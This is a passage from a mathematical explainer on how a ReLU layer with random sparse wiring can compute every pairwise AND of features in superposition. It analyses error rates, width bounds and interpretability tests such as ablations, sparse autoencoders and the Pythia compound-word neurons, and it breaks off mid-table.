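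Universal AND, or U-AND, is the task of giving every pairwise AND an ε-linear representation in one layer, using as few neurons as possible. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a research note that later grew into a paper, motivates the task with a vision model that might detect a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". The note does not claim that real networks contain a layer with one output per pair. Later parts of a network would read only the ANDs they use.

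In the basic version, the layer receives the feature values directly, as in the truth table of the previous section. Each neuron has weight 1 on each feature independently with probability $p$ and weight 0 otherwise, and every neuron has bias $-1$. Each neuron therefore applies the previous section's "at least two" counting gate, without the correction for larger counts, to a random subset of the features.

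One such output gives little information, because a neuron wired to 100 features turns on for any of 4,950 pairs. The neurons wired to both features of a given pair form that pair's shared set, and all of them turn on when the pair is active. When a different pair is active, the only neurons in the shared set that turn on are the few also wired to both features of that other pair. The read-off for the AND is the unweighted average of the outputs over the shared set.

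### The sizes of the sets

Hänni and colleagues choose $p=\log^2 m/\sqrt d$. A neuron is wired to $n$ given features with probability $p^n$, so the expected number of such neurons is $p^n d$.

| Neurons wired to | Expected number | With $p=\log^2 m/\sqrt d$ | With $d=1{,}000$, $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one given feature | $pd$ | $\sqrt d\,\log^2 m$ | 100 |
| two given features | $p^2d$ | $\log^4 m$ | 10 |
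| three given features | $p^3d$ | $\log^6 m/\sqrt d$ | 1 |
| four given features | $p^4d$ | $\log^8 m/d$ | 0.1 |

If $p$ is too small, some pairs share no neuron, so nothing can represent their AND. A given pair shares no neuron with probability about $e^{-p^2d}$, and there are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so $p$ must be at least roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$ for every pair to share a neuron. If $p$ is too large, many neurons in a shared set are also wired to other active features. To keep this rare, $p$ must be well below $1/s$.

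*Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned set of notes on the construction, applies the two conditions to figures from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. With about 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them active, and 500 neurons, $p$ must be above 0.18 to cover the pairs. To limit the interference, it must be below 0.1 for ten active features or 0.05 for twenty, so no value meets both conditions. At $p=0.03$, only 36% of the pairs share at least one neuron. Together, the conditions require $d>2s^2\ln m$, or about 1,700 neurons for ten active features and 6,600 for twenty.

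### Neither, one or both features active

Take a neuron in the shared set of features 1 and 2, and let $B$ be the number of other active features wired to it. Its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2+B-1).$$

Each of the other active features is wired to the neuron with probability $p$, independently of the rest, so $B$ is binomial. That distribution determines the mean output, which is also the mean of the read-off because averaging over the shared set doesn't change the mean. The numbers in the table are for 1,000 neurons, $p=0.1$ and four active features in total, with a shared set of exactly ten neurons.

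| Active features of the pair | Output of one neuron | Mean read-off | Value in the example | Standard deviation, one neuron | Standard deviation, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $\mathrm{ReLU}(B-1)$ | $sp-1+(1-p)^s$ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| one | $B$ | $(s-1)p$ | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| both | $1+B$ | $1+(s-2)p$ | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The hardest case is a half-present pair, where only one of the two features is active. That feature exactly cancels the bias, so every other active feature wired to the neuron adds its full value to the output. When neither feature of the pair is active, the bias cancels the first active outside feature, so the neuron produces output only if a second is active. For small $p$, the mean error is about $\tfrac12 s^2p^2$ for an absent pair, compared with about $sp$ for a half-present one. As the table of set sizes shows, interference requires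 neurons wired to three particular features for a half-present pair and four for an absent pair.

When both features are active, the excess is almost as large as when only one is, but it does not cause a thresholding error. All weights are positive, so interference can never lower a read-off, and an active pair always reads at least 1.

A more negative bias doesn't help here as it did for the single-gate neurons of the previous section, because an outside feature can now add as much to a neuron's weighted sum as feature 1 or 2 does. If a neuron is wired to features 1 and 2 and to an outside feature, its weighted sum is the same when feature 1 and the outside feature are active as when features 1 and 2 are active, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Only the rest of the shared set can distinguish them, since most of those neurons are not wired to the outside feature.

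Averaging over more neurons narrows the spread but does not reduce the mean error of $(s-1)p$. Subtracting a constant and rescaling removes some of this error, because the means for a half-present and a fully active pair differ by $1-p$ however many other features are active. This lowers the largest error in the three example means from 0.30 to 0.11. But the constant is correct for only one value of $s$. With two active features instead of four, the mean for a half-present pair is 0.10 rather than 0.30.

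### The example in full

With a shared set of ten neurons, some pairs can be misread. For a half-present pair, the sum of the ten outputs is binomial with 30 trials, and the read-off exceeds 0.75, the midpoint between the two means, about 0.8% of the time. Since the read-off for an active pair is never below 1, the threshold can be raised to just under 1, which cuts this to 0.05%. When four of 1,000 features are active, there are 3,984 half-present pairs, so about 2 would still be misread as active.

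Random wiring does worse because it doesn't give every pair ten shared neurons. The number a pair shares has a standard deviation of about 3. Around 1% of pairs share three neurons or fewer, and about 22 pairs share none. A pair that shares only one neuron reads as active whenever that neuron fires for any reason. With the threshold just under 1, an average input therefore produces about 11 false ANDs among pairs with one feature active and about 31 among pairs with neither active, compared with 6 true ones. Pairs with neither feature active are individually the least likely to cause an error, but there are 495,510 of them, and nearly all of their errors come from the pairs that share the fewest neurons.

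Adding neurons quickly reduces the number of false ANDs. A layer of 2,000 neurons still has only one neuron for every 250 gates, but with the same $p$, the average shared set has 20 members and the expected number of false ANDs per input falls from 42 to about 0.1.

The construction relies on features being exactly 0 or 1. Two features with value 0.5 add up to 1 and leave their shared neurons off, and a single feature with value 2 turns on every neuron it is wired to. Hänni and colleagues list features with more than two values as future work.

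### Eight logarithms

The first theorem of Hänni and colleagues states that, for a fixed $s$ and large enough $m$, a layer of width

$$d=O\!\left(\frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

gives every pairwise AND an ε-linear representation on all inputs with at most $s$ active features. The number of pairs grows like $m^2$, so in the long run the saving is enormous.

The formula is of little use at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues note that $\log_2^8 m$ is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ for a million features. If the unstated constant is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the width is $2.5\times10^{12}$, five times the number of pairs. Even with $\varepsilon$ set to 1, the formula gives a smaller width than one neuron per pair only above roughly 110,000 features. The prescribed $p$ is not a valid probability until $d$ exceeds $\log^4 m$, so the example above uses a value of $p$ chosen by hand.

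The logarithms come from the proof more than from the wiring. Hänni and colleagues want every set in the argument to be close to its expected size, so they make the shared sets much larger than the average read-off requires. For a half-present pair, they also count every affected neuron as if it had the largest possible interference, which bounds the error by a multiple of $s^2\log^2m/\sqrt d$. They round the total up to $\log^4 m/\sqrt d$, and solving for $d$ gives the eighth power of $\log m$. Because $s$ is fixed, its powers are absorbed into the constant, so the theorem doesn't describe what happens when the number of active features grows with $m$.

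A direct calculation gives a far smaller width. Suppose there are a million features, at most four of them active, with $p=0.075$ and $d=100{,}000$. By a Chernoff bound, the readout for a given half-present pair is $\tfrac12$ or more on a given input with probability below $3\times10^{-32}$. There are about $1.7\times10^{29}$ ways to choose four active features and a half-present pair, so the expected number of failures is below 0.01. The other two cases add much less to this number. More than 99% of random wirings therefore represent all 499,999,500,000 ANDs to within $\tfrac12$ on every allowed input, with one neuron for every five million gates.

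In this calculation, $p$ stays proportional to $\varepsilon/s$ instead of shrinking as $m$ grows, so the width grows like $s^3\log m/\varepsilon^3$. Higher accuracy or more active features therefore increase the width much more than a larger total number of features does.

### What existence means here

The proof that one wiring works for every input uses the same counting. Hänni and colleagues show that, for any one input, a random wiring fails with a probability that shrinks faster than every power of $1/m$. For fixed $s$ there are fewer than about $m^s$ inputs, so the failure probabilities still add up to less than 1, and at least one wiring works for every input. For large $m$, most wirings do, so a designer could draw one at random.

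Picking the neurons in a pair's shared set for the read-off requires knowing the wiring. The theorem does not guarantee that a read-off learned from a limited number of examples would find these neurons. It also does not establish whether gradient descent would produce such a layer, a question that *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines by training one-layer networks on U-AND.

These results are compatible with the lower bounds on width that Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, although those bounds seem too large at first. The bounds apply to networks that must be able to carry out any task in a large family, and U-AND is a single task.

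### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

So far, each feature had its own input coordinate. Inside a network, the layer is more likely to receive a vector $x=\sum_k f_k\phi_k$ whose feature directions overlap. Hänni and colleagues keep the same random wiring and replace each feature $f_k$ with its read-off $\phi_k\cdot x$. A neuron's input weights are then the sum of the directions of the features it is wired to.

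This brings back the interference of the previous section. Each inactive feature wired to the neuron now contributes about $\sqrt{s/d}$ instead of exactly zero, if the input vector also has $d$ dimensions and the directions are random. The neuron adds up about $pm$ of these, so the total noise in its pre-activation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{pms}{d}} .$$

With $d=1{,}000$, $p=0.1$ and four active features, this is $0.02\sqrt m$. It is 0.2 for 100 features, 0.63 for 1,000 and 2 for 10,000, where neurons fire regardless of what is active. At this size, the noise becomes a problem before there are more features than dimensions, so the method benefits from superposition only in much wider layers.

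The noise stays small as long as $pms$ is small compared with $d$. Since $p$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors, $m$ can grow to about $d^{3/2}$, so the width has to be about $m^{2/3}$. Hänni and colleagues give this exponent in their abstract, but in their theorem they claim a width of about $\sqrt m$, and in the proof sketch they say only that tracking the errors carefully gives this width. For a million features, the two widths are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

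The paper does not reconcile the two. A later theorem, on small circuits, combines a width of $\sqrt m$ with an error of $m^{-1/3}$. The errors in these constructions usually shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, which is $m^{-1/3}$ when $d$ is $m^{2/3}$ but only $m^{-1/4}$ when $d$ is $\sqrt m$. So $m^{2/3}$ is the safer figure for this wiring with random directions.

Neither exponent is a limit on what a ReLU layer can do. Hänni and colleagues also state that $m$ can be any fixed power of $d$ if the weights are dense and random rather than sparsely wired. Their theorem only requires that some set of feature directions works, so the directions can be chosen to match the wiring. Let $\phi_k$ be the 0/1 vector marking which neurons are wired to feature $k$. Entry $i$ of the stored vector is then exactly the number of active features wired to neuron $i$. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU reproduces the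 basic network with no added noise, and the width is again a power of $\log m$. Superposed inputs therefore require extra width only when the directions are fixed in advance without regard to the wiring.

If a network needs only certain ANDs, its wiring can be chosen to compute them. Hänni and colleagues sketch a version for a chosen list of about as many pairs as there are features. Both features in each pair connect to the same random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons. The wiring can be sparser overall because the chosen pairs no longer depend on chance to share neurons. A feature that belongs to very many pairs would still connect to too many neurons, so the proof splits the list into groups in which no feature appears in too many pairs. *Computation in Superposition* estimates that the number of ANDs a layer can compute this way is on the order of its number of weights.

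### ANDs of more than two features

For an AND of $n$ features, Hänni and colleagues change the bias to $-(n-1)$ and average over the set of neurons wired to all $n$. Each such set has $p^nd$ members, so the wiring must be denser to keep the set from being empty, and Hänni and colleagues use $p=\log^2 m/d^{1/n}$.

With 1,000 neurons, having about ten wired to every feature in an AND requires a connection probability of $p=0.1$ for two features, 0.22 for three and 0.32 for four. The denser wiring causes more interference. With four active features, the average readout for a three-way AND is 1.22 when it is true and 0.43 when only two of its three features are active. For a two-way AND, the averages are 1.20 when it is true and 0.30 when only one of its two features is active.

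The number of neurons needed for a given error rises steeply with $n$. On the hardest input, $n-1$ of the features are active and the mean error is roughly $sp$, which shrinks only like $1/d^{1/n}$. Halving the error therefore takes about $2^n$ times as many neurons. Hänni and colleagues state a much smaller width for this case, $\tilde O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, where the tilde means that they ignore powers of $\log m$. But in their sketch they argue only that the interference vanishes for large $d$, and when the read-off is a plain average, the stated dependence on $\varepsilon$ holds for $n=2$ but not for larger $n$.

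Neurons with bias $-1$ can supply larger ANDs as well. Let $A_{12}$ be the average over the neurons wired to features 1 and 2, and so on. Then

$$f_1\wedge f_2\wedge f_3\;\approx\;A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}-A_{123}.$$

With all three features active, the first three averages are about 1 each and the last is about 2, because its neurons receive three active features. The result is $3-2=1$. With only features 1 and 2 active, it is $1+0+0-1=0$. The same neurons can therefore provide ANDs of both two and three features. However, the errors of four averages add up, and every triple still needs a few neurons of its own.

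### From ANDs to any small Boolean function

Every Boolean function of a few features can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of all sizes. For each row of the function's truth table where the output is 1, there is a product that equals 1 on that row and 0 on all others. Its factors are $f_k$ for each feature present in the row and $1-f_k$ for each feature absent. The function is the sum of these products. Expanding them gives a weighted sum of products of features, and each product of features is an AND because the features are 0 or 1.

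For example, "feature 1 and exactly one of features 2 and 3" is true on two rows:

$$f_1f_2(1-f_3)+f_1(1-f_2)f_3=f_1f_2+f_1f_3-2f_1f_2f_3 .$$

If a layer ε-linearly represents all three ANDs on the right, then one linear read-off computes the whole function with error at most $4\varepsilon$. Constants and single features can bypass the layer, as in the previous section.

Hänni and colleagues use this to fit small circuits into one layer. In a circuit of two-input gates that is $L$ gates deep, each output depends on at most $2^L$ features. They therefore place $2^L-1$ groups of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND from 2 to $2^L$. A circuit three gates deep already needs seven groups and ANDs of up to eight features.

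Accuracy becomes the limit before the groups run out. By the previous section's error bound, computing the parity of eight features with a total error below a third would require each AND to be accurate to about 0.0001. Under the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule, that accuracy multiplies the width by $10^8$ for pairs alone, and the larger ANDs need more. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that the width of this single layer is exponential in the depth of the circuit. For deeper circuits, they return to pairwise ANDs, with a separate layer for each level of gates.

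## Which neurons fire for which combination of features

In the random-subset network, each neuron is on exactly when at least two of the features it is wired to are active.

With only feature 1 active, no neuron has two active inputs, so the whole layer outputs zero, just as it does when nothing is active. With features 1 and 2 active, the neurons in their shared set, written $\Gamma_{12}$, output 1 and all others output 0. With features 1, 2 and 3 active, the neurons that are on form the union

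$$\Gamma_{12}\cup\Gamma_{13}\cup\Gamma_{23}.$$

A neuron wired to all three features lies in all three sets and outputs 2. In the running example with 1,000 neurons and $p=0.1$, about 28 neurons are on when three features are active, of which about 27 output 1 and one outputs 2.

The pattern for any input is the union of the shared sets of its active pairs. The outputs are not quite the sum over those pairs, because a neuron with $k$ active inputs belongs to $k(k-1)/2$ of the sets but outputs only $k-1$. If $\mathbf 1_{ij}$ is the vector with a 1 for each neuron wired to both $i$ and $j$ and a 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf 1_{ijk}$ is the same for three features, the layer's output is exactly

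$$a=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\mathbf 1_{ij}-\sum_{\text{triples}}\mathbf 1_{ijk}+\sum_{\text{fours}}\mathbf 1_{ijkl}-\dots,$$

with the sums taken over the active features. For four active features, the corrections affect fewer than four neurons on average, so the output is very nearly a sum of six pair vectors.

No weight is negative, so activating another feature never turns a neuron off. No neuron can therefore detect "feature 1 without feature 2". For the same reason, an extra active feature can make absent pairs look active but can never correct such a mistake.

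### When an absent pair looks active

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are active and feature 4 is not. A neuron in $\Gamma_{14}$ has feature 1 as an active input, so it is on if it is also wired to feature 2 or 3. If this holds for every neuron in $\Gamma_{14}$, all the neurons shared by features 1 and 4 are on even though feature 4 is inactive.

The chance that every neuron in a pair's shared set is on depends almost entirely on the size of the set. When four features are active and only one of them belongs to the pair, each neuron in the set is on with probability $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. The chance that all are on is therefore about 27% for a set of one neuron and about two in a million for a set of ten. If neither feature in the pair is active, each neuron is on with probability about 5%.

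With random wiring, some pairs of features share very few neurons. About 218 of the 499,500 pairs share exactly one, and because there are only 1,000 neurons, two of these pairs share the same neuron in about 24 cases. Those two pairs produce identical patterns, so a decoder that uses only this layer can't distinguish them. If the wiring isn't random, similar features could cause the same problem even for pairs that share many neurons. For example, if features 2 and 4 were wired to nearly the same neurons, the pair of 1 and 4 would look active whenever 1 and 2 were.

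### Neurons that sit at zero

The bias of $-1$ leaves many neurons exactly at their threshold. With four active features, the 1,000 neurons divide up as follows.

| Active features wired to the neuron | Expected neurons | Pre-activation, bias $-1$ | Output, bias $-1$ | Pre-activation, bias $-\tfrac32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 656 | $-1$ | 0 | $-\tfrac32$ |
| 1 | 292 | 0 | 0 | $-\tfrac12$ |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 1 | $\tfrac12$ |
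| 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 | $\tfrac32$ |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | $\tfrac52$ |

About 52 neurons are on. Another 292 have a pre-activation of exactly zero, so even slight symmetric noise turns on about half of them, just as it turns on a single AND neuron with this bias about half the time. With fewer active features, neurons turned on by noise make up an even larger share of those that are on.

| Active features | Neurons on without noise | Neurons at exactly zero | Extra neurons on with slight noise | Extra neurons as share of all that are on |
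|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 180 | 90 | 90% |
| 3 | 28 | 243 | 122 | 81% |
| 4 | 52 | 292 | 146 | 74% |

The read-off hardly changes, because the extra outputs are tiny. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a neuron at zero outputs 0.004 on average, and the mean read-off for a half-present pair rises from 0.300 to 0.303. So a layer can compute its ANDs about as accurately as before even when most of its "on" neurons are unrelated to any active pair.

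If the noise stays below $\tfrac12$, the same two fixes as for a single gate restore the pattern: lowering the bias from $-1$ to $-\tfrac32$, or keeping it at $-1$ and counting a neuron as on only if its output exceeds $\tfrac12$. The cut-off is usually better because it doesn't change the network. Lowering the bias halves the output for two active inputs, and doubling the outputs brings it back to 1. Two, three and four active inputs then give outputs of 1, 3 and 5, compared with 1, 2 and 3 under the original bias. These larger outputs raise the mean read-off from 0.30 to 0.33 for a half-present pair and from 1.20 to 1.40 for an active pair.

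Neither remedy works for large noise. When the layer reads features from random overlapping directions, as in the previous section, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.2 for 100 features and 0.63 for 1,000. At 0.2, the cut-off wrongly includes about two neurons and excludes less than one correct neuron on average. At 0.63, it wrongly includes about 68, which is more than the total number of correct neurons, and excludes about ten correct ones.

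This noise is also a fixed function of the input. The same combination of features always turns on the same wrong neurons, so repeating it can't average out the errors. Varying the other active features helps, but it doesn't reduce the interference that comes from the pair's own two directions.

### Reading pairs from patterns and from magnitudes

An observer who knows the wiring can decode pairs in two ways. The first is the averaging read-off from the previous section, with a threshold of 1, or slightly lower to allow for noise. The second ignores magnitudes and counts a pair as active if every neuron its two features share is on. Without noise, both methods detect every active pair whose features share at least one neuron. For inputs with four active features, and therefore six active pairs, the table gives the expected number of pairs per input wrongly decoded as active. It excludes the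 roughly 22 pairs with no shared neuron.

| Rule | No noise | Slight independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average output is about 1 or more | 42 | 42 |
| Every shared neuron is on | 17 | 240 |
| Every shared neuron is above $\tfrac12$ | 17 | 17 |

On clean inputs, the firing pattern identifies pairs more reliably than the average output, because a single silent neuron shows that the pair is absent, but in an average a neuron with output 2 can make up for a silent one. Under slight noise, the silent neurons often fire, and the number of false pairs rises to 240. The cut-off at $\tfrac12$ lowers it again.

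Decoding the features first makes better use of the pattern. An active feature has about 27 of its 100 neurons on, and an inactive one about 5. Counting a feature as active when at least 16 of its neurons are on wrongly includes an inactive feature on about one input in ten and misses an active one on about 3% of inputs. Taking all pairs of the decoded features then gives about 0.4 false pairs per input.

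Slight noise makes active features easier to tell apart from inactive ones. Each neuron the noise turns on is connected to exactly one active feature, because neurons with no active input have a pre-activation of $-1$, which is too low for slight noise to turn them on. An active feature then has about 64 of its neurons on, while an inactive one has about 20. The extra neurons are false positives for someone looking for ANDs, but they carry information about the single features.

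### Tests on a real layer

One could check whether a trained layer computes ANDs this way by comparing it with two simpler designs, one with a neuron for each gate and one with a neuron for each feature. The numbers below assume either no noise or a cut-off that removes it.

| Measurement | Random subsets | One neuron per gate | One neuron per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on for a single feature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
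| Neurons on for a pair | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Neurons common to the patterns of pairs (1,2) and (1,3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neurons common to the patterns of pairs (1,2) and (3,4) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs affected by removing one neuron | 4,950, by about 10% each | 1, completely | 999 |

Silence for single features is the simplest prediction, but real inputs rarely contain just one feature. The other active features can be held fixed instead. Record the layer's output with both features of a pair present, with each one alone and with neither, and compute

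$$\Delta=a(1,1)-a(1,0)-a(0,1)+a(0,0)$$

for every neuron. Any neuron that responds linearly gives zero, by the identity that ruled out linear read-offs of AND. In the random-subset network with bias $-1$, a neuron wired to both features gives $\Delta=1$ if no other active feature reaches it. If one or more do, its output goes up by 1 with each feature of the pair, so it is in its linear range and gives $\Delta=0$. Neurons outside the shared set always give zero. With two other features active, the test therefore finds about eight of a pair's ten shared neurons and no wrong ones. Repeating it in different contexts finds the rest.

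Two pairs of features with one feature in common share an average of one of their ten neurons, while two pairs with no common feature share an average of 0.1 neurons. If the ten neurons were chosen at random and independently for each pair, both averages would be 0.1, so the larger overlap between related pairs is a sign that the layer is wired feature by feature. Because the expected overlap is only one neuron, the measurement has to average over many pairs.

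Removing neurons tests whether later layers use these sets. Without interference, the readout for an active pair is exactly 1, and setting $r$ of its ten neurons to zero lowers it to $1-r/10$. With a threshold of 0.75, the gate still fires with two neurons removed, but not with three. Removing all ten eliminates the pair's AND signal. Other pairs that share one of its features lose about 10% of their signal, and unrelated pairs lose about 1%. As a control, removing ten random neurons should reduce every pair's signal by about 1%.

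One can also copy the outputs of $\Gamma_{12}$ to $\Gamma_{34}$ instead of removing them, which should make later layers behave as if features 3 and 4 were both present. Shi and colleagues describe a successful case of such copying between single features in a small trained network.

These predictions depend on clear-cut sets, which training may not produce. The networks in *Compressed Computation* solve the all-pairs AND task with dense circuits, unlike constructions that need sparse weights to limit interference. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a code learned on a continuous task resembles the random subsets, but it describes the match as "suggestive rather than exact". A layer could fail the silence and overlap tests and still compute ANDs in superposition in another way.

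### Word pairs in Pythia

An early search for such neurons in real language models focused on compound words. Language models split text into tokens, which are often single words, so "social security" becomes two tokens that together mean something different from either one. A neuron that detects the phrase computes the AND of "the previous token is social" and "the current token is security".

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested 21 compound words on the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to a few neurons, to find neurons that fire for a word pair but not when either word appears in a different pair. This criterion is close to the silence test. For each compound word, they found many neurons that each separated these cases almost perfectly.

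On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. The researchers showed three neurons from one layer that fired for "social security". Each was mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present, but other inputs also activated it, some more strongly than "social security" did. Summing the three outputs separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations. The researchers believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

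A read-off over a shared set would look like this, though the conditions here are easier than in the example with four active features. Each position in a text has only one current token and one previous token. If a neuron detects only these features, no other active features can interfere, and a wrong pair can activate at most the few neurons that its set shares with the right pair's set. In the idealised network, however, every neuron would then output 0 or 1. The Pythia neurons responded more strongly to some other inputs than to the compound word, so their magnitudes mattered.

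Three neurons are fewer than the ten in a shared set, and fewer still than the sets in the proof, which grow like $\log^4 m$. Hänni and colleagues point to this difference and expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few features confined to one or a few neurons. The two findings are compatible because a sparse probe selects a small group that classifies the examples well enough, so it would stop at three even if seven more neurons carried the same signal.

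Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases occur mainly in the models' early layers. Their idealised model of compound-word detection has such neurons, and so does the random-subset network. A neuron wired to 100 features has a weight vector of length 10, compared with 1.4 for a neuron that computes a single AND, and both have bias $-1$. Large weights with negative biases are weak evidence for any particular wiring, since they show only the size of the weights and biases.

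They warned about a misreading that the silence test could help catch. Suppose a probe needs three neurons to detect living female soccer players. The neurons could jointly represent the AND of these properties in superposition, or they could separately represent "living", "female" and "plays soccer", with the probe combining them. Both cases give a poor one-neuron probe and a good three-neuron probe, but in the second case each neuron fires for its own property even when the other two are absent.

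Judging a neuron by the examples that activate it most can also mislead. One Pythia neuron responded to many things, but 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". The random-subset network has the same problem. With four active features, about 93% of the inputs that turn on a given neuron give an output of 1. The other 7%, where three or four of the neuron's features are active together, give a higher output. The top examples are therefore unusual combinations, and they are a poor guide to the 4,950 pairs to which the neuron responds.

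In the same study, some neurons appeared to respond to a single broad context, such as French text. Setting one such neuron to zero in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model raised the prediction loss on French by 8% on average and left other contexts nearly unaffected. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%. Damage confined to one context suggests a dedicated neuron, because removing a shared one should slightly damage many unrelated gates. The much smaller effect in the larger model could mean that other neurons carry the same information, but removing one neuron at a time can't show this.

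### What a sparse autoencoder would find

All of these tests need to know which features to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to discover them from activations alone. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes it, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of values,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),$$

and a decoder reconstructs $x$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by these values. The directions form the dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the values in $z$, so that only a few dictionary elements are active at a time.

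An ideal sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of the random-subset network would have one element per pair of features, with direction $\mathbf 1_{ij}$. When four features are active, six elements would be active and would account for about 93% of the variance in the outputs. The rest comes from neurons that receive input from three or more active features. This solution also has a lower sparsity penalty than copying the neurons one by one. If dictionary directions have length 1, the values of the six pair elements add up to about 19, compared with about 56 for copying the neurons.

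But one element per pair means 499,500 elements, each active on only about one input in 83,000. A dictionary of a few thousand elements is too small to hold them all. It could instead learn one element per input feature, pointing along that feature's neuron set. Four active elements plus a constant would then explain about 44% of the variance, with values adding up to only about 11. So a small dictionary, or one trained with a strong penalty, would probably find single features, even though the layer's neurons never respond to one feature alone. Someone inspecting the dictionary might conclude that the layer stores its inputs and miss that it computes ANDs.

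Hänni and colleagues therefore suggest that dictionaries should grow with the square of the layer's width, which they admit is computationally challenging. For 1,000 neurons this gives a million elements, enough for every pair. They base this on an estimate that a network can store and compute with about $d^2$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. As Shi and colleagues point out, this estimate is informal, not a theorem. It also doesn't limit how many ANDs one layer can make readable. In the previous section's example, a layer of 100,000 neurons made about fifty times $d^2$ ANDs readable.

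Hänni and colleagues' other suggestion is a noise filter for the encoder, which sets values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to zero and leaves all others unchanged. All interference in this layer is positive, so a ReLU alone removes none of it. Adding a negative bias helps but also lowers the correct values. With a bias of $-0.5$, a ReLU turns the mean read-offs of 0.30 for a half-present pair and 1.20 for an active one into 0 and 0.70. The noise filter with $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives 0 and 1.20. As an alternative, they suggest keeping only the largest positive and the largest negative values.

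Later work on a similar encoder has produced mixed results. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the values with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign. It reports better results on four language models than the established designs TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU, which removes values below a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that AbsTopK reconstructs activations less accurately than TopK on a Pythia model and the image model DINOv2, and mentions differences in training as a possible reason. Neither result is much evidence about AND layers, because both works use negative values to let one element represent two opposite concepts, and an AND has no negative value.

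Theory doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder would find the pairs, either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that the true features are active independently of each other. That assumption fails for ANDs, even if the underlying features are chosen at random. With four active features, exactly six pairs are active every time, and if the pair of 1 and 2 is active, the pair of 1 and 3 is about 170 times as likely to be active as usual. The most direct test is to train sparse autoencoders on networks whose mechanism is already known. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss* announces plans to use its reverse-engineered network as a ground truth for testing interpretability methods.

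### Activations with no exact off state

Many current language models don't use ReLUs, so this may not apply to them. A common smooth alternative is GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A GELU neuron's output is not exactly zero over any range of inputs, so the layer has no flat-sided regions and, strictly speaking, no activation patterns.

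The gates still work when GELU replaces ReLU. With bias $-1$, a GELU neuron outputs about $-0.16$, $0$, $0.84$ and $1.95$ for zero, one, two and three active inputs, while a ReLU neuron outputs $0$, $0$, $1$ and $2$. In the example with four active features, the mean read-offs for absent, half-present and active pairs change from 0.06, 0.30 and 1.20 to $-0.06$, 0.26 and 1.06, so the gap between half-present and active pairs shrinks only from 0.90 to 0.80. Tripling the neuron's weights and bias and dividing its output by three brings GELU to within 0.0014 of the ReLU in all these cases. This works because features that are exactly present or absent produce only whole-number pre-activations.

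The rule that every positive output counts as on does not carry over to GELU. The cut-off at $\tfrac12$ still works, because 0.84 lies above it and 0 and $-0.16$ lie below. Tests in a modern network should therefore use the pattern of outputs above a cut-off, which also works when a ReLU layer is noisy. Pythia uses GELU, so the compound-word results already come from neurons with no exact off state.

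Hänni and colleagues say in an appendix that another of their constructions, which uses random weights, works for any reasonable nonlinear activation. Their argument is about what can be read off the layer, and it does not establish that any such layer has a clean pattern of which neurons fire for which combinations of features.

Gated layers differ more, because each neuron takes two weighted sums of the input, applies a smooth function to one and multiplies the result by the other. If one sum is $f_1$ and the other is $f_2$, the product is zero unless both features are active, so the neuron computes AND up to a constant factor and needs no bias. But a neuron whose sums both include the same feature responds even when only that feature is active. If each neuron in a gated layer of 1,000 used two independent random subsets of the features with $p=0.1$, about ten neurons would respond to any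 single feature. The layer would then fail a test that requires neurons to output zero for single features, even though it computes ANDs. The comparison of four inputs still works because $\Delta$ is zero for a neuron that responds to only one of the two features and nonzero for one that multiplies them.

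## Random Gaussian weights: ANDs that can be read but were not built

The random-subset layer has to be designed, with a chosen connection probability and every bias set to $-1$. Hänni and colleagues also prove a theorem about a layer that isn't designed to compute ANDs. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, and its biases are all zero. With high probability, every pairwise AND has an ε-linear representation in this layer. For a fixed number of active features, the width only has to grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from powers of $\log m$. Networks usually start training from similar random weights, so the ANDs could be readable before the network has learned anything.

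The read-off for features 1 and 2 uses only the signs of the weights. It adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and multiplies the result by a constant. About half the neurons fall into each group.

### Two features with nothing else active

We measure the weights in units of their standard deviation, so a neuron's weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two features are standard normal variables.

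| Active features | Mean output, same signs | Mean output, opposite signs | Difference | Difference divided by 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
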